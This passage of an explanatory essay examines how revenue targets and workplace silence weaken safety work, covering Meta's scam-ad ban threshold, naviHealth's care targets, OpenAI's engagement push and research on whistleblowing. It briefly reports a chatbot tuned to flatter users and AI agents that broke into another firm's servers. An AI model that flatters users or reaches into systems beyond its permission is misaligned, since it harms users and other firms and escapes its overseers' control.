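Stone said the documents "present a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Reuters did report that some documents included congratulations to staff for reducing scams, and outsiders can't tell what the rest of Meta's files contain. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025. The fall in reports is encouraging, but Platformer doubts its significance because Meta estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly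 rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages. People may stop reporting when nothing happens. No platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams, so outsiders can't check whether Meta does worse than its competitors.

### What the 95% threshold implies

A threshold for banning advertisers is a judgment about how bad two kinds of mistake are. Let *p* be the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster, *W* the cost of banning an honest advertiser and *M* the cost of missing a fraudster. If Meta bans the advertiser, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*, since the ban is a mistake only if the advertiser is honest. If Meta does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. A ban is therefore the better choice when:

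*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, or *p* / (1 − *p*) > *W* / *M*

At the threshold, the expected harm from banning, (1 − *p*)*W*, equals the expected harm from not banning, *pM*, where *p* is the probability of fraud, *W* is the harm from a wrongful ban and *M* is the harm from a missed fraudster. With *p* = 0.95, this gives *W* / *M* = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. A company that bans only above 95% certainty therefore treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as harmful as a missed fraudster.

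Among 100 advertisers who are each 90% likely to be fraudsters, about 90 are defrauding people and 10 are honest. Meta would ban none of them, which makes sense only if banning the 10 honest businesses would do more harm than letting the 90 fraudsters keep advertising. If banning an honest advertiser were only as bad as failing to ban a fraudster, it would make sense for Meta to ban anyone more likely than not to be a fraudster.

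For comparison, the 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ratio is treated as a break-even point, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Meta therefore required more certainty to close an advertising account than Blackstone's ratio would require for a criminal conviction. A wrongful ban can ruin a small business that finds its customers through Facebook, but Meta can reverse the ban after an appeal, whereas someone who has sent their savings to a scammer rarely gets them back.

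Meta may never have made this calculation, and penalty bids complicate it. Since 2024, Meta has charged suspected fraudsters more when it doesn't ban them, which prevents some of the fraud. If the higher price prevented half the harm and cost honest advertisers nothing, a 95% threshold would imply a ratio of 9.5 to 1. The calculation also assumes that 95% of advertisers who score 95% are fraudsters. If the system tends to overstate the risk, the threshold is less lenient than it looks.

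The ratio also depends on whose costs Meta counted. Meta earns revenue from fraudsters it fails to catch and loses revenue when it wrongly bans a business. A company that considered only its own income would therefore want a very high threshold, even if it had no particular sympathy for honest advertisers.

### ChatGPT's "Code Orange"

A commercial target can put pressure on safety work even when safety isn't part of it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and said they felt they had lost a friend.

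In October, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, issued a "Code Orange" message. Four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he wrote of "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and said the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Staff had until the end of the year to raise daily users by 5%. The same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company later let customers choose a friendlier personality for the chatbot.

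OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says that people who return must find ChatGPT useful. Its staff could have met the goal of 5% more daily users with faster answers or better search, without making the chatbot flatter people. But they had less than three months, and they already knew that a warmer, more agreeable chatbot could bring users back. Emotional dependence takes longer to appear than a rise in daily use, so a team could meet the deadline before anyone saw the harm.

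OpenAI had also begun to test for emotional reliance that October, so staff were now measuring both tasks instead of just one. GPT-5.1 Instant's lower score came a month after the Code Orange, but no public evidence shows that the target caused it.

### The naviHealth targets

Managers at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, allegedly used an algorithm's forecasts as targets for their staff. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for people with Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of six million others to forecast how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need.

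Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news outlet STAT, described the targets in November 2023, using internal documents and interviews with three former case managers. Case managers collect a patient's records, run the algorithm and recommend either more care or an end to payment, and a physician makes the final decision. In 2022, naviHealth wanted case managers to keep nursing home stays within 3% of the number of days nH Predict forecast. In 2023, it cut the margin to less than 1%.

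The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the algorithm gave ten patients ten days each, their stays could total no more than 101 days. If one of them developed pneumonia and needed 20 days, the other nine would have to leave a day early on average to meet the target. A case manager who judged one sick patient's needs honestly would therefore find it harder to give the others the time they needed.

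Whether a single case manager stays within such a narrow margin also depends largely on luck. Suppose she has 300 patients a year with an average forecast of 17 days, and the length of stay they need varies around the forecast with a standard deviation of 8 days. Even if the forecasts are right on average, her patients' average stay will vary by chance with a standard error of 8 / √300 ≈ 0.46 days. A 1% margin is only 0.17 days, so she would miss the target by chance about 36% of the time, compared with about 13% under the 3% margin. The surest way for her to avoid missing it is to end some stays early.

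Ross and Herman found the 1% target in a document setting out one case manager's goals for 2023. A naviHealth spokesperson said that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance. If someone missed it, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look into the reasons, and they would not apply it to an individual patient's care. A 1% target could be sensible for the company as a whole, because chance differences between patients would largely cancel out across hundreds of thousands of them, but they would cancel out less across one case manager's patients.

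The former employees, however, said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal. They also said that their managers rejected most requests for a longer stay, and that case managers were sometimes afraid to ask. One former employee, the occupational therapist Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal is not clear evidence that missing the length-of-stay target alone could get someone fired.

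UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or rewards employees for doing so. It said medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. Its Optum division, which bought naviHealth in 2020, describes the tool as a guide for families and caregivers, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. Even if physicians make every final decision, they would still be relying on case managers who had a reason not to ask for more days.

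*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the share of requests for advance approval of post-hospital care that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The staff called the figures troubling whether algorithms or people were responsible, but did not determine which were. These refusals also come before care begins, whereas the naviHealth targets concern when it ends.

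Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. People often cite the case for a "90% error rate" in the algorithm. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Even if both numbers are right, the few who appealed probably had stronger cases than most, so the error rate for all denials could be much lower.

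The judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would decide on coverage. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators going back to November 2017. UnitedHealth must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and any projections of the savings from buying naviHealth. These records could show whether managers punished staff for departing from the forecast. The court did not rule on whether nH Predict decides coverage.

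In its September *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations and any liability. It also points out that the court has not yet certified the case as a class action, so the plaintiffs can't yet sue on behalf of other patients. In May, in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and told both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Those dates may have changed, because in her September *Scheduling Order* (2026) she asked the parties to propose extensions.

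### When a spending limit is defensible

A limit on what safety may cost can be reasonable. Meta could eliminate most scam ads by accepting only advertisers whom its staff had met in person, but this would shut out many honest small businesses. Insurers have a similar argument, because some patients stay in nursing homes longer than they need to. Spencer Perlman, a health care analyst who criticises the use of algorithms "as gospel", told Ross and Herman that there is "undeniably waste" in traditional Medicare. If a company forbids employees to weigh the cost of safety measures, they will do it anyway without writing it down.

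The pharmacy chain with the faulty chatbot could set a reasonable limit on lost sales by comparing them with the cost of the harm. Its bot causes about one serious bleed every 50 days. If the chain values the harm of each bleed at $100,000, the fault costs $2,000 a day. Blocking all questions about medicines would lose $5,000 a day in sales, while blocking only questions that mention blood thinners would lose $200. A limit of $1,000 a day would correctly allow the narrow block and rule out the broad one.

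Suppose a later update makes the bot give dangerous advice about dozens of other drugs, raising the harm to $20,000 a day. Only the broad block would work, and it is now well worth its cost, but the guardrail still rules it out. The original limit was sensible because it was based on an estimate of the harm, but it became indefensible when that estimate changed and the limit stayed the same.

Meta's guardrail was a percentage of revenue, so it would not have changed if scams had doubled. In the documents Reuters saw, Meta compared its income from scam ads mainly with the fines it might have to pay. It expected penalties of up to $1 billion. It was earning $3.5 billion every six months from scam ads with a "higher legal risk". According to a November 2024 document, that revenue would almost certainly exceed the cost of any settlement. Meta's leaders had decided to act only in response to impending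 regulation, according to the same document. Stone denied that this was company policy.

A comparison with fines leaves out users' losses. A scammer will keep buying ads only if victims lose more than the ads cost, so users usually lose more than a dollar for each dollar Meta earns from a successful scam campaign. If Meta gave users' losses the same weight as its own revenue, it would keep blocking ads until the remaining suspects were fairly likely to be honest, even if the lost revenue exceeded $135 million.

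Meta estimated that checking the identity of every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue, and decided not to do it unless lawmakers required it, according to Interaksyon's *Meta created 'playbook' to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which carries one of the Reuters articles. Taiwan then threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed its profits there, and the company hurried to verify its advertisers.

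Taiwan's digital ministry said that its stricter rules reduced investment scam ads by 96%. In Meta's own tests, verification reduced scam ads by up to 29% in markets that required it. Meta also found that its system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead. This is a good reason not to judge a control by its results in one market, and also a reason to verify advertisers everywhere.

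A target for reducing a known harm makes the remaining harm permanent when nobody plans further reductions. Meta's targets for the share of its revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods were 7.3% at the end of 2025, 6% at the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027, so the planned reduction almost stops in the last year. The share can also fall while the amount stays the same. Meta's revenue was $164.5 billion in 2024, and a 10.1% share of that is about $16.6 billion. If revenue grew by 20% a year from 2024, Meta could meet every target and still earn about $16.5 billion from these ads in 2027.

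Some controls would cost little compared with the harm they prevent. Rob Leathern, who used to lead Meta's work against bad advertisers, told Lazarus that a platform can measure how often each partner agency's ads break the rules and drop those agencies that stay above a threshold. This would mainly affect the worst agencies, though in China some of them were also among the biggest spenders.

A revenue limit can help a company catch mistakes in its fraud controls. If a new fraud filter costs far more revenue than its designers expected, it may be blocking honest businesses, and someone should check before it blocks more. If the ads turn out to be scams, the company should raise the limit. Stone's statement that 0.15% was not a hard limit would matter a great deal if Meta used the limit this way, but the public documents don't include a case in which the vetting team reached it and got permission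 to go further.

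## Why employees who see a risk stay silent

Former employees said naviHealth's case managers were sometimes afraid to request longer nursing home stays for patients. The former employees also said that managers rejected most of these requests, so even a case manager who wasn't afraid might have stopped asking. Fear and futility both lead to silence, but a company has to deal with them differently, because a promise not to punish anyone does little for an employee who expects her manager to ignore her.

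An employee may also keep quiet because she assumes someone else will speak up. This can happen even where speaking up is safe and managers listen.

### What researchers have found about silence at work

*Organisational silence* is the widespread withholding of concerns by employees who think that speaking up is dangerous or useless. Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational silence*, introduced the idea and proposed a theoretical model to explain it. In their model, managers who dislike criticism, or who believe that employees act mostly in their own interest, tend to make decisions themselves and rarely ask for other views. Employees notice this and talk about it, until most of them believe that raising problems is unwise. New recruits can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever having raised a concern. The article did not test the model.

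NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an *Industry Week* survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and advertising, whom they found through part-time MBA classes. According to Psych Safety's summary of the research, also titled *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, 34 of them (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The concern they most often withheld, which 15 of the 40 mentioned, was that a colleague or supervisor was doing a bad job. People who approved the launch of an AI system can easily take a warning about it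 as criticism of their work.

The interviewees most often stayed silent because they feared that others would see them in a bad light, which would damage relationships they valued. The third most common reason was the belief that speaking up would make no difference, according to NYU Stern's *Research in the News*. One interviewee said of a comment they withheld that "it was unlikely to change anything".

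The 85% figure is weak evidence that employees often stay silent about safety risks. Almost anyone who has worked for several years will remember one occasion when they held back, and many of the issues had nothing to do with safety. A sample of forty MBA students from one university is also too narrow to show how common silence is elsewhere. The reasons participants gave for staying silent are more useful than the percentages.

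For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company. *Psychological safety* is team members' shared belief that they can take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. In teams with more psychological safety, people were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and these teams also performed better. Edmondson measured everything over the same period, so good performance may also have made people feel safe.

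In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson had expected nurses in well-led units to make fewer mistakes with drugs, but those units had higher recorded error rates. Her explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report errors. A company that judges its AI teams by how few concerns they raise could therefore praise a team whose members are too frightened to raise any.

James Detert and Edmondson looked at the beliefs behind silence in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), which describes four studies, beginning with interviews of about 190 employees at a multinational company. They found that people follow unspoken rules about speaking up, which they have usually absorbed over the years and seldom tested:

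- Don't criticise something your boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak until you have solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

In the later studies, people who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent. An employee who learned them in a previous job can therefore stay silent even under a manager who would have welcomed the warning.

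The rule about solid data works badly for language models, though it is reasonable in many workplaces because it saves managers from chasing every hunch. The customer-service agent at the pharmacy chain has a single transcript and can't reproduce the error, and the people who tested HH for OpenAI could say only that it felt off. If the agent waits until she has proof, which she probably can't get by herself, more customers will get the dangerous advice every day.

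### A decision rule

A simple model shows how fear and futility combine. An employee speaks if:

*q* × *b* > *r* × *c*

Here *q* is the chance that her warning changes the outcome, *b* is the value she puts on changing it, *r* is the chance of retaliation and *c* is how much retaliation would harm her. *Retaliation* means dismissal, demotion or other punishment for raising a concern. The units of *b* and *c* don't matter as long as they are the same.

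Suppose an employee thinks her warning has a 10% chance of working and values success at 50. She puts the chance of retaliation at 20% and the harm it would do her at 40. The expected benefit is 5 and the expected harm is 8, so she stays silent. The table shows what happens when the chances change.

| Situation | *q* × *b* | *r* × *c* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values (*q* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2) | 5 | 8 | Silent |
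| Retaliation half as likely (*r* = 0.1) | 5 | 4 | Speaks |
| Warning twice as likely to work (*q* = 0.2) | 10 | 8 | Speaks |
| Retaliation and success both very unlikely (*q* = 0.01, *r* = 0.02) | 0.5 | 0.8 | Silent |

In the last row, the company has cut the risk of retaliation by 90%, but the employee still says nothing because she has almost no hope of changing anything. An anonymous hotline could have the same result if nobody acts on the calls.

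Employees can face retaliation without losing their jobs. Milliken and colleagues' interviewees worried more about how others would see them, a harm that is less severe than being fired but much more likely. If the employee thinks there is a 50% chance that colleagues will consider her a troublemaker, and rates the harm of this at 12, her expected harm is 6. That outweighs an expected benefit of 5, even if nobody would ever fire her.

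Speaking up is also much riskier for some employees than for others. An engineer with savings and other job offers risks less than a colleague whose visa depends on the job. At AI companies, employees can also stand to lose very valuable shares. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million in equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement.

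The rule also explains why staying silent can be sensible for an employee but bad for everyone else. In the rule, *b* measures only how much she personally values preventing the harm, perhaps out of conscience or professional pride. If preventing it is worth 1,000 to customers on the same scale, a 10% chance of doing so is worth 100 to them, far more than the 8 she would lose by speaking up. But she would bear that loss herself, and if she stays silent, the customers never learn that she could have helped them.

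Few people make this calculation explicitly, and some speak up even when it favors silence. They may feel that silence would make them complicit, or fear that investigators will later ask why they said nothing. The rule omits both of these reasons to speak up. It is most useful for asking which of the four quantities a company could change.

### When everyone waits for someone else

Employees who would report a risk if only they knew about it may stay silent when others know too. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modelled this in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In his model, *N* people see a problem, and one warning is enough to fix it. Everyone gains *U* if at least one person speaks, but each person who speaks loses *K*, which is smaller than *U*, so each would prefer someone else to do it.

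If nobody can see what the others are doing, each person speaks with some probability. Let *s* be the chance that any one of them stays silent. An employee who speaks gets *U* − *K* for certain. If she stays silent, she gets *U* unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability *s* to the power *N* − 1. In equilibrium she must be indifferent between the two, because otherwise she would always speak or never speak:

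*U* − *K* = *U* × (1 − *s*^(*N* − 1)), so *s* = (*K*/*U*)^(1/(*N* − 1))

The chance that all *N* people stay silent is *s* to the power *N*, or (*K*/*U*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1)). If speaking costs a fifth of what it gains (*K*/*U* = 0.2), this gives:

| People who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 12 | 14% | 17% |

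A risk that twelve people know about is about four times as likely to go unreported as one that two people know about. As the group grows, the chance that nobody reports the risk approaches 20%.

Experiments support part of this. In 1968, Darley and Latané had students listen over an intercom to what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others were listening. If five real witnesses had each behaved like the second group, the chance of nobody helping would have been 0.69⁵, or about 16%, almost the same as the 15% for a lone witness. If each had been as likely to help as a lone witness, the chance would have been less than 1 in 10,000.

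Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested Diekmann's model with groups of different sizes in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (2017). Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the model predicts, but larger groups were also less likely to have no volunteer at all. This suggests that extra witnesses add protection, though less than one would expect, so it would be wrong to tell a company that it is safer if fewer people know about a risk.

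Another assumption of the model is that a single warning is enough. Inside a company, a manager may ignore one tester but not ten, so an employee who knows that others have spoken may have more reason to join them. Speaking together also makes retaliation harder. In July 2026, more than a thousand staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). But a general appeal like this is easier to sign than a statement that a particular product is hurting people and a particular manager approved it.

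For specific warnings, the first row of the table suggests an inexpensive remedy, which is to name one person responsible for reporting faults in each deployed system. In this model, someone who knows that she is the only person responsible for reporting a fault will always speak. But the named person must actually do the job. Naming an ethics unit makes product managers less likely to speak if they assume the unit is handling a problem, and this does harm if the unit hasn't noticed the problem either.

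### Evidence from people who build AI

Research on software and AI engineers suggests that many see problems but doubt they can do anything about them. David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 for *It's about power* (2023), a study of software engineers' ethical concerns. Participants' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist at all. Insecure jobs and immigration status made some reluctant to press a concern, and those who did press one often failed because of company incentives. Widder and colleagues concluded that even engineers in fairly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve their concerns, and that training people to spot ethical problems would not be enough.

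That study came early in the generative AI boom, but the University of Manchester's 2026 interviews had similar findings. The researchers spoke to AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research organisations, and called their situation "ethical awareness without ethical agency". The engineers described deadlines, tick-box compliance and reward systems that favoured speed over careful work. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, said they worked in organisations "where raising concerns costs you professionally".

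Under the decision rule, these engineers faced both a low *q* and a high *r* × *c*. Better ethics training might raise *b*, the value they put on preventing harm, but the researchers report that the engineers already cared. The researchers plan a larger survey, which could show how common this is.

The sense of futility may be stronger at the companies that build the largest models. According to Brookings, perhaps no single employee there can stop a release, because training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the leaders control that money. Some employees have resigned after discovering how little influence they had, and others with similar views took their place. *From Dual-Use Awareness to Dual-Use Agency* argues that researchers whose civilian work ends up in military and surveillance systems may recognise the danger but have no say in how others use their work.

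Executives seem more optimistic than employees about speaking up. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees in the UK, 90% of the executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. But three in ten employees thought it unsafe to report an AI system's harmful or unethical behaviour because they feared retaliation. Among employees, 28% had seen AI tools at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased.

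Writer, which sells an AI platform to businesses, ran the survey and has an interest in making companies worry about the AI tools they already use. The gap is also smaller than it first appears, because up to 70% of employees may feel safe, and an executive could fairly describe that workforce as comfortable overall. Most of the people surveyed use AI at work rather than build it, so the survey provides little evidence about engineers at AI companies.

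Still, executives are likely to be too optimistic, because they form their impression from the employees who talk to them. Someone who is afraid to report a faulty AI system is unlikely to tell an executive that she is afraid, so executives can mistake employees' silence for contentment.

### The "adult mode" dismissal

Employees estimate the risk of retaliation partly from what happens to colleagues, and they often can't find out why a colleague left. In early January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, after a leave of absence. Her team wrote rules and safeguards for how people could use the company's products. Before her dismissal, she had told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode", the planned feature for erotic conversations with ChatGPT. She also thought that OpenAI's protections against child exploitation content were too weak and that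 the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers well enough. Landymore reports these objections in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, based on the Wall Street Journal's anonymous sources.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* reports that OpenAI told Beiermeister it was dismissing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure "was not related to any issue she raised".

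The public evidence doesn't show which of them is right. Her concern about teenagers proved well founded, because the age check made many mistakes. The feature, which OpenAI shelved in March, still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). But someone can be right about a product and still have discriminated against a colleague. The timing is equally weak evidence, because people who object to company plans sometimes lose their jobs for other reasons.

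Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to strengthen protection for AI whistleblowers, write that almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. They call this "its own message to everyone still inside the company". The decision rule shows how that message could keep an employee silent even if they aren't convinced that OpenAI retaliated.

An employee at a hypothetical company starts out thinking there is a one-in-three chance that her employer punishes dissent. She thinks companies that punish dissent fire 30% of people who object to their plans, while tolerant companies fire no one for objecting. Her estimate of *r* is therefore 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.1. With the other values as before, the expected loss from speaking is 4 and the expected benefit is 5, so she would speak.

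Then the company fires a colleague who had objected to a launch and gives an unrelated reason. Suppose that at either kind of company, 10% of people in such jobs lose them for unrelated reasons. An objector's chance of being fired is then about 40% at a company that punishes dissent and 10% at a tolerant one. Because the firing is four times as likely at a company that punishes dissent, the odds that she works for one rise from 1:2 to 2:1, a probability of 2/3. Her estimate of *r* doubles to 2/3 × 0.3 = 0.2, the expected cost of speaking up rises to 8, and she stays silent.

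At this point she thinks there is a 50% chance that the company fired her colleague for objecting. That doubt alone was enough to change her decision, even though she has accused nobody of lying and may defend the company to her friends.

If the company could prove that its reason was true and unrelated to the objection, her estimate would fall back to 0.1 and she would speak again. But even an employer that has behaved properly may be unable to prove this. For example, it can hardly publish the evidence for a discrimination complaint without exposing the people involved. Even a justified dismissal can therefore deter employees from speaking, and a company that wants to hear warnings has to deal with that effect.

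The numbers are invented, and real employees have other evidence. Colleagues who worked with Beiermeister may have had good reason to believe one side. Other staff also had doubts about adult mode, and The Next Web describes their objections as part of the pressure that led OpenAI to shelve it. An employee who learned this might reasonably conclude that warnings at OpenAI are more likely to work than she had thought. But employees are likely to overestimate the danger of speaking up, because objectors who keep their jobs don't make news the way dismissals do.

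In a similar dispute, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around October 1, 2026. It said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers say this was a pretext. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, a non-profit the company had brought in to examine how its AI agents broke into the servers of another firm, Hugging Face. He said OpenAI told him he was being fired for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing.

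Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for her work and had been unable to get it removed. OpenAI told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Nolan (2026) notes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that the public doesn't know exactly what information they shared or with whom. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and these dismissals may have been justified.

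The researchers warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely. Wang described the message as "you could be next, without being told why". OpenAI told staff the opposite in an internal memo: "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." But an employee who works with outside evaluators may believe the memo and still not know what Korbak is supposed to have said to METR, so she can be sure of not repeating it only by telling METR as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear without discussing the three cases by stating in writing what staff may share with evaluators and who can approve sharing anything else.

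## How managers filter, postpone or overrule a warning

An employee who does speak up usually tells her own manager, who decides whether to pass the concern on and how to word it. *Filtering* is the loss or softening of a warning as it passes through layers of management. If the warning reaches executives, they may still postpone a decision or overrule the people who raised it.

### How a warning weakens on the way up

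People hold back bad news even when they had nothing to do with it. In *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had students take a phone message that asked another participant to call home about very good or very bad news. Students with bad news were less likely to tell him what kind of news it was. Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for "keeping mum about undesirable messages". A manager whose own product is at fault has much more reason to keep quiet than those students had.

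In *The reluctance to report bad news on troubled software projects* (2003), H. Jeff Smith and Mark Keil modelled how people decide whether to report a problem. In their model, someone reports a problem only after judging that it needs reporting and feeling personally responsible for doing so. The paper is purely theoretical, but Keil, Andrew Snow and Linda Wallace later surveyed project managers for *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting* (2007). They estimated that 60% of status reports were biased, and that the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic.

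A warning can weaken as managers pass it on, even if nobody lies. In the pharmacy chain, the team leader reduced the agent's warning about warfarin and ibuprofen to "occasional inaccurate product information, one report". His manager might then list "minor content issues" in a weekly summary, and the head of digital services might mark the chatbot green in a monthly one. Each could defend what they wrote, but nobody reading the monthly summary would guess that a customer might bleed to death.

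If a warning must go through five managers, and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it has a 33% chance of reaching the top intact (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Raising each manager's chance to 90% would increase this to 59%. Cutting the number of managers to three instead would increase it to 51%. Adding a second, independent route with the same 33% chance would give the warning a 55% chance of arriving intact by at least one route. But two routes inside a company are rarely independent, and the second adds much less if both go through managers who fear the same boss.

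Softening adds up in the same way. If an employee rates a danger at 9 out of 10 and each of five managers lowers the rating by 15%, the executive at the top sees a 4. This is hard for the executive to correct for, because some managers soften heavily while others pass on exactly what they heard.

Some filtering is necessary, because an executive who received every concern in a large company would have no time to judge any of them. Employees at the pharmacy chain raise 100 warnings a year, of which ten are correct. If five managers in turn each pass on 90% of the correct warnings they receive and half of the mistaken ones, about six correct warnings and three mistaken ones reach the executive. The share that is correct rises from a tenth to two-thirds, but the managers have discarded four correct warnings that the executive cannot know existed. Occasionally checking a random sample of the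 discarded warnings would give an estimate of how many were correct.

### Why decision-makers discount what they hear

In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), Michael Cuellar, Mark Keil and Roy Johnson studied the *deaf effect*, a decision-maker's failure to act on bad news reported to them. In their role-playing experiment, participants received a warning about a troubled project and decided whether to continue it. Participants found the warning more relevant, and were less willing to continue, when the messenger was credible.

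In *Collaborative partner or opponent* (2016), Arno Nuijten, Mark Keil and Harry Commandeur found that managers paid more attention to an auditor they saw as a partner than to one they saw as an opponent. An employee who objects often may come to look like an opponent and get less attention, even if she is right every time. Participants in role-playing experiments have no bonus or launch date at stake, so the effect may be stronger in real companies.

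A manager who has heard many false alarms from one team can reasonably give its next warning less weight. But managers often can't tell which warnings were false alarms. Suppose an employee reports a real fault that causes visible harm in only one month out of 20. A manager who overrules her and checks a month later has a 19 in 20 chance of seeing no harm. He may conclude that she was wrong and trust her less next time.

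Managers can postpone a decision without rejecting the warning by asking for more evidence. Whether that is a sensible compromise depends on what the system does in the meantime. In the pharmacy example, the narrow block on questions about blood thinners costs $200 a day, and the fault, if real, causes $2,000 of harm a day. If the chief operating officer thinks there is a 20% chance that the fault is real, the expected harm is $400 a day, so it makes sense to block those questions while staff investigate. Leaving the bot unchanged in that time would make sense only if the chance were below 10%.

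### How exceptions become normal practice

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of failure in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. Under the design, hot gas was not supposed to damage these rings at all, but engineers found such damage as early as the second shuttle flight. They analysed it, concluded that the rings still had enough safety margin, and approved further flights. They did the same when worse damage appeared, and eventually accepted as a risk what they had once considered a violation of the design. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

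On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F, that of the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation after a private discussion.

Vaughan argues that the managers followed NASA's procedures, which by then treated damaged seals as normal, and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch, blamed the managers far more than Vaughan does.

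The shuttle's 24 earlier successes were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would be 38% (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). But the engineers presented a weaker case than the data allowed, because they left out the flights with undamaged seals. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights, it found seal damage on all four launches at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The data for this comparison were available that evening and might have persuaded a sceptical listener.

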